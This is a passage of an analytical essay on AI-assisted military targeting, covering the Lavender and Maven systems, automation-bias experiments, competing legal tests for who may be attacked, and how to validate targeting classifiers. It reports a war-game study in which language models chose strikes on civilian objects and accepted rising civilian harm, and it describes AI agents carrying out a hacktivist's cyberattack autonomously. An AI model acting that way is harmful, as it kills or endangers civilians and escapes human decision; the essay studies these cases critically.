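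The score doesn't help the reviewer decide whether the man meets the legal definition. If she can see how the four features add up, she at least learns that his phone changes contributed 2.4 points and can ask why he made them. But if she only reads the same four facts and also finds them suspicious, she repeats the classifier's calculation less precisely.

In the invented territory of a million adults, review removes far more of the classifier's errors when the analyst has new evidence. The classifier flags 24,000 fighters and 9,700 other people. Suppose an analyst who rereads the same records approves 95 per cent of the flags on fighters but also 90 per cent of the flags on others, because the classifier flagged those people for having records like a fighter's. An analyst who has surveillance footage, messages or witnesses approves the same share of the flags on fighters but only 20 per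 cent of the flags on others.

| Review | Fighters approved | Others approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 9,700 | 71% |
| Checking only that the person is male | 24,000 | 7,000 | 77% |
| Rereading the same records | 22,800 | 8,730 | 72% |
| Examining new evidence of conduct | 22,800 | 1,940 | 92% |

With these figures, the 20-second check is better than rereading the file, and an officer could truthfully report that it removes mistakes. But it leaves 7,000 civilian men on the list, and repeating it would not identify any of them.

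### Cadets and aircraft

Even an analyst with good evidence may defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing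 and training" or was still being tested. In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

In those easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. They estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's showed automation bias. The public's rate is still about twice the cadets', but for both groups the risk when the AI is wrong is about twice what the overall totals suggest.

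The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description of the testing is accurate. An officer who hears that Lavender is right 90 per cent of the time will reasonably trust it more, even if that figure only measures how often it correctly identifies affiliation with Hamas.

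Kahn and colleagues found that cadets failed to switch to correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. That result is harder to accept because the 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the count seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The wider concern is still reasonable, since reviewers can also reject good information. The researchers cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew had overridden the ship's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

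The comparison can't establish why the cadets did better. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but it could reflect who gets into West Point as much as what the academy teaches. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

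Extending the findings from aircraft to a person's legal status is a bigger step. Each aircraft had a correct answer, and in the easier rounds the evidence for it was in the picture, but no set of visible shapes identifies a continuous combat function. Participants also formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, while an officer using Lavender began with the machine's answer. The cadets were volunteers earning a small course bonus, and nobody was demanding more targets from them, as B. said his superiors did ("They really shouted at us"). The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the system has given no alert.

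Kahn and colleagues point out that an army can also cause errors by ordering its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. This is closer to the account of the Israeli officers, who said they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's decision as an order. An officer who follows that instruction isn't showing automation bias, and training him to be more sceptical would do little unless the army also let him act on his doubts.

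### Maven in Somalia

If software and human review together made targeting more accurate, civilian deaths might be expected to fall. Shabibi (2026) looked for such a fall in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from air strikes. The investigation covers Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose computer vision software finds people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and satellite images. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the software reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, where they were fighting the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab.

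Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side of that date:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to both, because its purpose was to find more targets faster, but so could other changes.

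In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded American special operations in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof about who could be targeted "changed dramatically". According to the Mail & Guardian, he also told Amnesty International that almost all military-age men in areas under al-Shabaab's control had become legitimate targets. US Africa Command disputed this but would not explain how it applied its standards. Bolduc left three months after the change, so he can't have seen much of how the new rules worked. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors.

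However, the looser rules cannot neatly explain the difference between the two periods, because they were already in force for about nine months of the earlier one. Separating their effect from Maven's would require knowing which strikes used the software, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. The investigation calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about the role of AI. Its narrower finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair, though the same figures don't show that Maven increased it. Palantir, which makes the system that displays Maven's results, replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no figures. The article contained no response from the Pentagon.

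The American military may not have the records that a review would need. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior technology official said at the time that machine learning had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked about his death for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the official had described. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Even less information is now available about Somalia, where Africa Command stopped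 sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

Unlike Lavender, Maven detects objects, and someone else has to decide who the people in a vehicle are. *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation (Shabibi, 2026), describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men were killed. The survivor, Barakat, said all three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person misjudged what it was doing there.

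Faster detection gives people more of these decisions to make. In 2025, according to Airwars, the head of the agency that runs Maven said the system could select or reject 1,000 targets an hour. He had also praised a 20-person targeting team for outperforming a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided the review of 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

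### Why counting the dead does not count the errors

An army can kill a civilian because it mistook him for a fighter or because he was near someone it had correctly identified as one. Death counts combine the two. In the invented campaigns below, each strike kills its target and a fixed number of civilian bystanders.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 |
| Targets who were fighters | 90 | 30 |
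| Bystanders killed per strike | 5 | 1 |
| Total deaths | 600 | 200 |
| Civilian share of deaths | 85% | 85% |

Campaign A misidentifies one target in ten and Campaign B seven in ten, yet the civilian share of the dead is the same because the campaigns differ in where and how the army attacks. In Gaza, two of +972's sources said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the IDF says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. One of the officers, A., gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians and observed that most of the people killed in such strikes were women and children, which would be true even if Lavender never made a mistake.

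This limits what anyone can learn about classifiers from Israel's database of named fighters. The database listed roughly 8,900 deaths, a figure the army disputes, and +972 Magazine used it to calculate that at least 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. If the calculation is right, it is strong evidence of the war's harm to civilians, but it does not give Lavender's error rate. The 83 per cent includes an unknown number of bystanders and of people killed in strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender. The calculation would also count fighters the army had never identified as civilians, and anyone wrongly entered in the database as a fighter.

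Conversely, a civilian count can omit people who were misidentified. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser targeting standards in Somalia could lead the military to count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. An army that accepted every man in al-Shabaab's territory as a target could kill a farmer, record him as a militant and report no civilian deaths. Airwars collects local reports instead of relying on the military's classification, but the death of a man killed alone on a remote road may go unreported. To measure misclassification, investigators would have to examine only the people an army aimed at and find out what each of those people had done.

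### Giving the definition to a language model

A language model has one advantage over the classifier that assessed the driver: someone can give it the ICRC's tests in words, ask about harm, causation and purpose separately, and have it list what the file doesn't show. It can also read the messages in the driver's chat group, which the classifier recorded only as a 1, and find that he mostly comments on photographs of his nephews. A human analyst could do this too, but not for 37,000 people in a few days. Airwars reported in March 2026 that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which American forces were using to help choose targets in Iran, included Anthropic's model Claude. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone asked Claude to judge a person's legal status.

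*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models treat the rules when they choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, choosing actions over several turns. All three chose to strike civilian objects, which the principle of distinction forbids, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average simulated civilian casualty value of their strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

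These models could almost certainly have explained the principle of distinction if asked, so knowing a rule did not reliably make them follow it. But choosing a strike in a war game is different from deciding whether a particular man meets a definition. Drinkall does not claim that the simulations had objectively correct answers, or that they predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. Newer models have also replaced all three. The large difference between Llama and Gemini is probably the more lasting result, because an army's choice of model also determines, perhaps without the army noticing, how often the rules will be broken.

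A model asked to apply a definition directly can be inconsistent in a different way. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* reports that models rejected some texts under a loose definition although the texts met a stricter one. An agency could check for similar lapses by asking the model the same question about the driver in several equivalent wordings. If the model's answer on whether he "takes a direct part in hostilities" changes between versions, the answer depends on the wording and not on anything he did.

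The agency would have to be careful about which wordings it treats as equivalent to the legal question. Asking whether a person is "involved in the war effort" is plainer, but it also covers financiers and factory workers, whom the causation test excludes. A model could answer that question correctly and consistently and still put civilians on the list.

Even if a language model consistently answers the right question, its evidence limits its accuracy. Suppose that 100 men have the same records as the driver, and 30 of them are fighters. A model that sees only those records receives the same text 100 times. If it calls all the men civilians, it classifies 70 correctly, and if it calls them all fighters, it classifies 30 correctly. Varying its answers at random can't raise the average number of correct answers above 70. A more capable model has the same limit, because nothing in the text distinguishes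 the fighters from the others. Doing better requires records that distinguish them.

The model may still write a persuasive explanation. Given four phone changes and a suspicious chat group, it could set out the ICRC's three tests correctly and conclude that the pattern "indicates" a combat function. An analyst with 20 seconds to review the case might find this more convincing than a score of 0.82 alone, although it rests on the same four features. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

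A model that applied the law faithfully would reject most of the names on a list built from phone habits, because proxy evidence nearly always leaves doubt and the law resolves doubt in favour of civilian status. This could make the model a valuable filter, since it would return to analysts only the files that contain evidence of conduct. But an agency under pressure for targets could get its list back by asking instead which of these men is most likely to be a militant. The presumption of civilian status has no bearing on a ranking, and the model would again be comparing the driver with known suspects.

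## Is the law precise enough to serve as the standard?

Someone has to choose a version of the legal definition before a language model or an analyst can decide whether the driver meets it. The ICRC's tests are one version, and a classifier that follows them faithfully may still depart from the version that a government or another group of lawyers accepts.

### Who belongs to an armed group?

According to the legal scholar Gloria Gaggioli, most specialists and states think a state fighting an armed group may attack the group's members much as it may attack soldiers. A minority think it may attack them only while they are directly participating in hostilities. Those who hold the majority view still have to decide who is a member.

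On the ICRC's view, members of an organised armed group may be attacked at any time only if they have a continuous combat function. Michael Schmitt, one of about forty experts whom the ICRC consulted, disagreed strongly enough to withdraw his name from the project, as did several others. In his best-known example, the enemy may attack an army cook at any time, but on the ICRC's view it may attack an armed group's cook only while he takes a direct part in the fighting, even if it is certain that he belongs to the group. Schmitt would make every member of an organised armed group targetable. Some experts wanted the narrower test because members are hard to tell from civilians, but he replies that the law already deals with this by presuming that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

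The ICRC compares the group's cook to a private contractor who supports a state's army and is a civilian even though he may do the same work as a soldier. That comparison suits someone who sells meals to the fighting wing, while Schmitt's suits a man who has joined the wing and takes its orders, but phone records could look the same for both.

The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual also has a broad test for who belongs to an armed group. Maddocks (2024), in *A Living Document*, explains that it covers people who perform tasks like those of a state army's combat, combat support or service support troops. The Manual lists signs of membership, such as following the group's directions, using its safehouses or travelling along its clandestine routes. People who are not formal members can still count as "constructively part of the group" if they substantially support its operations.

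Maddocks, who teaches law at West Point, finds the general approach reasonable but thinks some of the signs could make targets of people with only weak links to the fighting. The Manual supports several of these signs with American court cases about detention at Guantánamo Bay, although a state may detain people it may not kill. One court called a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence that a man was part of al-Qaeda. Where an armed group governs, however, residents may have little choice but to use its guesthouses and roads. Maddocks also notes that the Manual does not warn about groups with separate political or social wings, whose staff remain civilians.

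### The Israeli judgment of 2006

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the army's targeted killings in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. The government wanted the judges to recognise a third category, unlawful combatants, alongside soldiers and civilians. The judges declined under the law as it stood. They treated members of Palestinian armed groups as civilians, who lose protection only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities.

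The judges then read both parts of that condition broadly. People who plan an attack or send others to carry it out take a direct part, as does a driver who brings ammunition to where fighters will use it. Those who sell fighters food, give them money or general logistical help, or spread their propaganda do not. As for time, a man who has made an armed organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts stays open to attack between them. The Court reasoned, in a passage the ICRC quotes, that "the rest between hostilities is nothing other than preparation for the next hostility". Someone who takes part once or occasionally and then detaches himself regains his protection. The Court found no settled rule for cases between these two, so the army has to examine each one separately.

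The Court also required well-verified information about the person's identity and activities, and an independent investigation after each attack. The army may not kill a participating civilian if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest. Under this judgment, the army could act unlawfully by attacking a man even if a classifier had correctly identified him as a participant.

The table applies the four readings to the ministry driver and to two variations on his story.

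| Reading | Works for the ministry, as before | Works full time bringing food to the fighting wing | Takes rockets to a launch crew every week and is now at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Civilian | Civilian | Targetable if the trips show a lasting combat role |
| Schmitt | Civilian | Targetable if he is a member of the wing | Targetable if he is a member of the wing |
| US Manual | Civilian, though he may show some signs of membership | Probably targetable | Targetable |
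| Israeli Supreme Court | Civilian | Civilian | Targetable while the chain of trips continues |

None of the four readings makes the original driver a lawful target because of his job, his chat group or his phones. The law is therefore precise enough to rule out labelling civil defence workers as militants merely because Hamas's government employs them.

The middle column matters more for judging a tool that does flag only members of the fighting wing. Suppose the wing has 5,000 members, of whom 4,000 fight or command and 1,000 only cook, drive and repair vehicles. A tool that flags all 5,000 and no one else has a precision of 100 per cent on Schmitt's reading and 80 per cent on the ICRC's. In its statement about Lavender, the IDF said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, but it did not say whether this includes members who only do support work. Without that information,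 even a carefully measured error rate would be hard to interpret.

### Putting a number on doubt

Schmitt's argument depends on the presumption of civilian status, but the US Defense Department denied for several years that customary law contained one. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) quotes the Manual's original 2015 statement that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". The Manual already had its wide membership test when Krebsbach compared it with the ICRC's Guidance in 2017. In those years, then, the Department had a test much like Schmitt's but denied the safeguard that he thought made such a test acceptable.

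The department reversed its position in 2023. According to a press release quoted by The Debrief, the revised Manual describes a duty to presume that people are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". This wording does not specify how strong the indication must be.

Vestner expects AI to force armies to define doubt as a probability. His example threshold is 80 per cent certainty that a presumed civilian is not a civilian. Armies could set different thresholds for different situations, but he puts the minimum at 50 per cent, because below that uncertainty would exceed certainty.

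A little arithmetic shows what such a number implies. Let p be the probability that a man is a lawful target, C the harm of killing him if he is a civilian, and B the harm of sparing him if he is a fighter. If the army must choose now between attacking and letting him go, attacking has the lower expected harm when

(1 − p)C < pB, which means p > C / (B + C)

An 80 per cent threshold therefore fits an army that considers killing a civilian four times as bad as sparing a fighter. At 90 per cent the ratio is nine to one. At 50 per cent, Vestner's minimum, the two mistakes count equally, so the presumption matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. That is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to protect civilians.

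Vestner's 80 per cent threshold applies to the chance that the driver meets the legal definition. His score of 0.82 would pass it, but the score measures the chance that he carries the agency's label. If only half of the people with that label and records like his meet the definition, and nobody without the label does, his chance of meeting it is 41 per cent.

There is a good case for stating the required certainty as a number. At present, two commanders can both claim to have acted reasonably while one demands far more certainty than the other. A written threshold would let a court or an ally compare them, and might embarrass a government that had chosen a low one, such as 55 per cent. Targeting staff already use computers to estimate how many civilians a strike may kill, although a commander still decides whether that number is acceptable. Vestner thinks armies that operate together may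 come to share thresholds, which would make the law more precise. He acknowledges that states may refuse because they want to keep their freedom to decide.

Armies could also apply numerical thresholds to the duty to take precautions. Vestner suggests that an army might treat a precaution as not feasible if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicts sharply with military needs. An army might use such a rule to decide whether analysts have to watch the driver for another day. The rule would make a decision that now depends on a commander's judgment easier to examine, although the 20 per cent figure would still be a guess.

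Vestner's more troubling prediction is that armies may infer direct participation from a person's observable behaviour or the effects of his actions, using scenarios they define in advance. He compares this to signature strikes. A wounded fighter's protection can depend on whether he intends to stop fighting. As armies use algorithms more, Vestner expects them either to disregard that intention or to deduce it from something they can observe.

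Inferring purpose from behaviour is not new. The ICRC judges belligerent nexus by the design of an act, and its experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a person's private motives during an operation. But it matters which behaviour the army uses to infer purpose.

Suppose the army's lawyers decide that anyone who shares a chat group with a known militant and changes phones at least three times a year is participating in hostilities. The driver would then meet the army's definition without having done anything new. Testing the tool against that definition would reveal no errors, because the lawyers have defined participation as whatever the tool detects. They could keep the words "direct participation" in every order, and Vestner himself expects such terms to change in meaning even if their wording stays the same.

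Vestner discusses thresholds and behavioural scenarios together as ways to make the law more objective. But a threshold sets how sure an army must be that someone meets the legal definition, while a scenario built from phone habits replaces the definition. An army could adopt thresholds without adopting such scenarios. He also expects the new specifications to influence targeting decisions made without AI, so a poor scenario could affect those decisions too.

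### If nine in ten are fighters

Even an accurate probability that someone is a fighter may not be enough to justify an attack. Suppose an army knows from captured documents that 900 of the 1,000 men in a district are fighters, but does not know which ones. The men live in separate houses. Each has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, well above the figure in Vestner's example, so a simple probability threshold would permit an attack on all 1,000, including the 100 civilians.

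The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a milder version in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets or witnesses to show who paid, and the organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1 per cent, and a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely than not. If that probability is enough, the organiser can win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

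Most people think the organiser should lose, but the reason is hard to explain. Courts accept witnesses who are sometimes wrong, so the risk of error can't fully explain it. Raising the required probability doesn't remove the problem either, because if 990 of the 1,000 men in the district were fighters, the army could still attack the other ten without learning anything about them.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the evidence needs an appropriate causal link to the fact in dispute. If a witness saw a man climb a rodeo fence to avoid paying, his climbing caused her testimony, but the number of people who didn't pay has no such link to what he did.

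David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. If the man had bought a ticket, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. They connect sensitivity to incentives, because a spectator who expects to lose in court whether or not he pays has no legal reason to pay. Similarly, a man who expects the army to attack him because most of his neighbours are fighters gains less by staying out of the war.

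Both tests can separate useful records from weak ones. Suppose a phone was at a rocket launch site during each of the last four launches and nowhere near it at other times. If its owner was helping to fire the rockets, his part in the launches caused the record, which would probably not exist otherwise. The driver's phone changes fail both tests if his handsets broke, because he would have changed phones whether or not he was a fighter.

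A uniform passes both tests, although a few people in uniform may be civilians. Soldiers wear it because they are soldiers, and most would be wearing something else if they were not. The tests therefore allow ordinary fighting, which a requirement of certainty would make impossible. But neither Thomson nor Enoch and his colleagues were writing about war, and lawyers who reject statistical evidence in a civil trial may still accept that a soldier under fire can rely on it.

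The 90 per cent also depends on how the army describes the group. The same 1,000 men might divide like this:

| Group | Men | Fighters | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed by the ministry of public works | 200 | 108 | 54% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| Whole district | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

With an 80 per cent threshold, a man employed by the ministry is a target if the army judges him by the district as a whole, but not if it judges him by his employer. The percentages for the district and for the ministry's employees are both correct. A classifier also groups people, by treating those with the same features alike, so the percentage it assigns to him depends partly on which features its developers chose.

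### Does the presumption block the inference?

Article 50(1) presumes that a person is a civilian in case of "doubt", and a 10 per cent chance that a man is a civilian is some doubt. But armies could hardly fight if any doubt were enough to prevent an attack. The ICRC lets the necessary certainty vary with the circumstances, so on its reading the presumption sets a threshold and does not by itself rule out using statistics about a group.

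The duty to verify is a stronger barrier to the inference. An army that has only a figure for the whole district usually has no reason to attack a man asleep at home before finding out more about him. The law requires it to take feasible steps to do so, such as watching his house, reading his messages or asking an informant, even if the figure is 90 per cent. The Israeli judgment is stricter because it requires verified information about the person's own identity and activities, which a figure for his district cannot provide.

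In an urgent case, the army may have to decide with what it knows. Suppose ten men are approaching a checkpoint in one truck, and reliable intelligence shows that nine are fighters planning to attack it and the tenth is a civilian. The army can still treat the tenth man as a civilian, direct the attack at the other nine, and assess whether his expected death is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

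If the same ten men are asleep in ten houses and the army cannot tell which nine are fighters, ten separate strikes would kill the same people, but one strike would be aimed at a civilian with no fighter in the house. Proportionality can excuse an expected civilian death only in an attack on a lawful target. The total number of fighters and civilians killed therefore does not determine whether each strike is lawful, and an army may not attack everyone on a list just because the list is 90 per cent correct.

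### When the test no longer fits the facts

Even if lawyers agreed on one reading of the law, new technology could produce cases that the drafters did not foresee. Saito and colleagues examine one such case, in which a civilian uses AI to attack an enemy's military computers. They assume the act is harmful enough and has the necessary connection to the war, so only the causation test is in question.

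In the first scenario, a volunteer has a language model draft the code for an attack, then edits the code and launches the attack himself. In the second, an AI agent proposes each step and a person approves it. Both fit the ICRC's test because a person makes the decisions that lead directly to the harm.

The third scenario is harder. A hacktivist tells a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a Russian military logistics company's network, starts the system and walks away. Over the next hours or days, the agents explore the network, choose weaknesses, write the code and carry out the attack. Saito and colleagues know of no documented case of hacktivists doing this in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but they think the technical barrier is low.

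They argue that the attack fails both branches of the causation test. The harm follows many steps after the hacktivist's act, and the system chose those steps after he had left. Unlike a drone crew member, he is also not an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation, because no other people take part and the details of the attack had not been decided when he launched it. Under the ICRC's test, he would therefore count as an indirect participant, like weapons scientists and financiers, even though he chose a military target and started an attack on it.

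The obvious objection is that mines and computer worms also act after their users have left, and the ICRC accepts that delayed and remote weapons can cause harm directly. Saito and colleagues reply that the person who lays a mine or releases a worm has already fixed how it chooses its victims and what it does to them, whereas the AI agents make these decisions themselves. The difference is real, but it may not have the legal effect they give it. A court could decide that choosing the target and launching the attack is enough, however many decisions the software makes afterwards. In 2010, Schmitt criticised the phrase "one causal step" with the example of a civilian whose report on troop movements passes through an intelligence centre and a planning cell before anyone attacks. He thought the civilian was surely taking a direct part in hostilities.

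It is also unclear how long a civilian loses protection from attack. For computer attacks that require no travel, the ICRC limits the loss of protection to the immediate execution of the act and the preparations that form an integral part of it. If execution means starting the software, a hacktivist may regain his protection within minutes, while the attack is just beginning. If it means the whole attack, he could remain a lawful target for days, even at work or asleep.

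Saito and colleagues propose recording, on a five-level scale, how much of an attack the person specified at the start. At level 1 he gives the target, the method and every step, and at level 5 he gives only an objective. They find that levels 1 and 2 fit the causation test easily, while level 5 does not. They suggest that companies hosting AI agents could log the level, but acknowledge that a hacktivist who runs the software on his own computer would leave no such log.

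On this reading, two hacktivists could send identical traffic to the same military computers and have different legal positions because one typed out every step and the other typed only the goal. A classifier trained on network traffic could not distinguish between them, but it would no longer need to if states agreed that launching such an attack always counts as direct participation.

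## How can the flags be tested against the legal definition?

Once an army has chosen an interpretation of the legal definition, it can check whether the people its classifier flags meet it. Accuracy on held-back examples does not show whether they do, because those examples have the same kind of labels the classifier learned from. Psychologists have had a similar problem for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. They assess a test by its construct validity, the degree to which it captures the concept it is said to measure.

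Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that computer scientists need the same habit. One of their examples is a model that American health programmes used to find the patients who most needed extra care. Its developers had it predict the cost of each patient's care instead. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. Even perfect cost predictions would therefore have been a poor guide to who needed care. Only 18 per cent of the patients the model picked out were Black.

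### What it would take to measure "militant"

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity and treat each as a matter of degree. Four of them are especially useful here.

A measure has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. On the ICRC's reading, "militant" should cover people who still hold a lasting fighting role. The features behind the ministry driver's score of 0.82 omit that role and include his phone habits. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, gives the standard terms for these faults, which are construct under-representation for leaving out part of the concept and construct-irrelevant variance for letting scores depend on something else.

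A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same concept. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security. They discuss COMPAS, a score that estimates whether an American defendant will offend again. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest, so COMPAS would probably agree with any other score built on arrests, even if neither predicted crime well. Similarly, two lists of militants drawn from the same intelligence files would agree with each other.

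A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates with other concepts no more than the concept it is meant to measure does. Fighters in a group that governs territory probably know more ministry staff than other people do, so even a good score would correlate somewhat with ministry work. But if the score identifies ministry staff better than it identifies fighters, it mainly measures ministry employment.

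Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement. A score of 0.82 may be good enough for deciding whose file an analyst opens next but far too weak for deciding whom to bomb. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) therefore insist in *Position* that developers re-examine validity whenever they use a measure in a new context. The Israeli army reportedly went from using Lavender as an auxiliary tool to adopting its lists, which changed the evidence needed to justify relying on the software, even if the software itself stayed the same.

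### Does the score predict something else better?

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test of discriminant validity that does not require knowing anyone's true status. The tester chooses a "permissible" outcome, which is an imperfect but reasonable stand-in for the concept, and an "impermissible" outcome that the score should not track. For a targeting tool, these might be capture during fighting and employment by a ministry. The tester recalibrates the score separately for each outcome and calculates a penalty for the error in each person's prediction. The tool passes only if the penalties are significantly higher for the impermissible outcome.

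The British benefits system shows why such a test is needed. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to detect fraud, which depends on what the claimant intended. Coston recounts that the department used inaccuracies in claims as a stand-in for fraud, and these included honest mistakes. An army has the same difficulty when it cannot observe what a man intends.

Coston applied the test to COMPAS and could not establish that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether someone is under 25. The score also narrowly failed the test for race. Coston calls such results inconclusive, because a small sample can also produce them. A second model was trained to predict law students' first-year grades. For 91 per cent of the students, it predicted race with a lower penalty than it predicted any measure of academic success.

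That comparison is flawed because very common or very rare outcomes produce low penalties even when the score contains no information. In the law school data, 93 per cent of the students were white. Giving everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white produces an average logarithmic penalty of 0.25, while giving everyone a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades produces 0.69. Even random scores would therefore have seemed to predict race better than grades, and recalibration does not remove this advantage. In a territory where 3 per cent of people have a record of fighting and 20 per cent work for the government, a useless targeting tool could pass the test because it would seem to predict fighting better than government work.

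It is safer to compare the chance that the score ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, because this does not depend on how common the outcome is. For the law school model, Coston also reports this chance, which was 89 per cent for race and 63 per cent for first-year grades, so the concern about that model stands. For COMPAS, Coston reports 70 per cent for re-arrest, 69 per cent for being under 25 and 68 per cent for being Black, so the score identifies young people about as well as it identifies people whom the police will arrest again.

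Even a well-designed version of this test rules out only one wrong concept at a time. A tool could predict capture better than it predicts ministry work and still mostly be finding people who live near the front.

### Turning the law into questions

To test the flags directly, someone has to decide whether flagged people meet the legal definition. Wallach and colleagues recommend defining a concept explicitly before designing a way to measure it. This separates disputes about what the concept means from disputes about whether a procedure measures it. An army could write, for example, "a person who, on the date of the flag, has a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding the group's attacks". A lawyer who thinks the group's cooks are also targetable could then object to the definition without knowing anything about classifiers.

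Developers should not choose the definition on their own. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, who weighed validity against simplicity, cost and how easy an outcome was to predict. Some switched to another outcome when the first proved too hard to predict. Developers who built a targeting tool this way might choose affiliation because the agency already has it on file. Handing the choice to a language model would not help. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out that AI can draft scoring rules cheaply but cannot determine which one answers the researcher's question.

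The next step is to split the definition into its legal elements. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) does this for the European Union's minimum standard for criminal hate speech. Its decision tree requires a post to target a group defined by race, religion, descent or origin, and to incite hatred or violence against it. In a trial with 156 invented posts, German prosecutors who relied on their training agreed well with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of the law agreed poorly, while those who used the decision tree agreed more often, both with one another and with the prosecutors.

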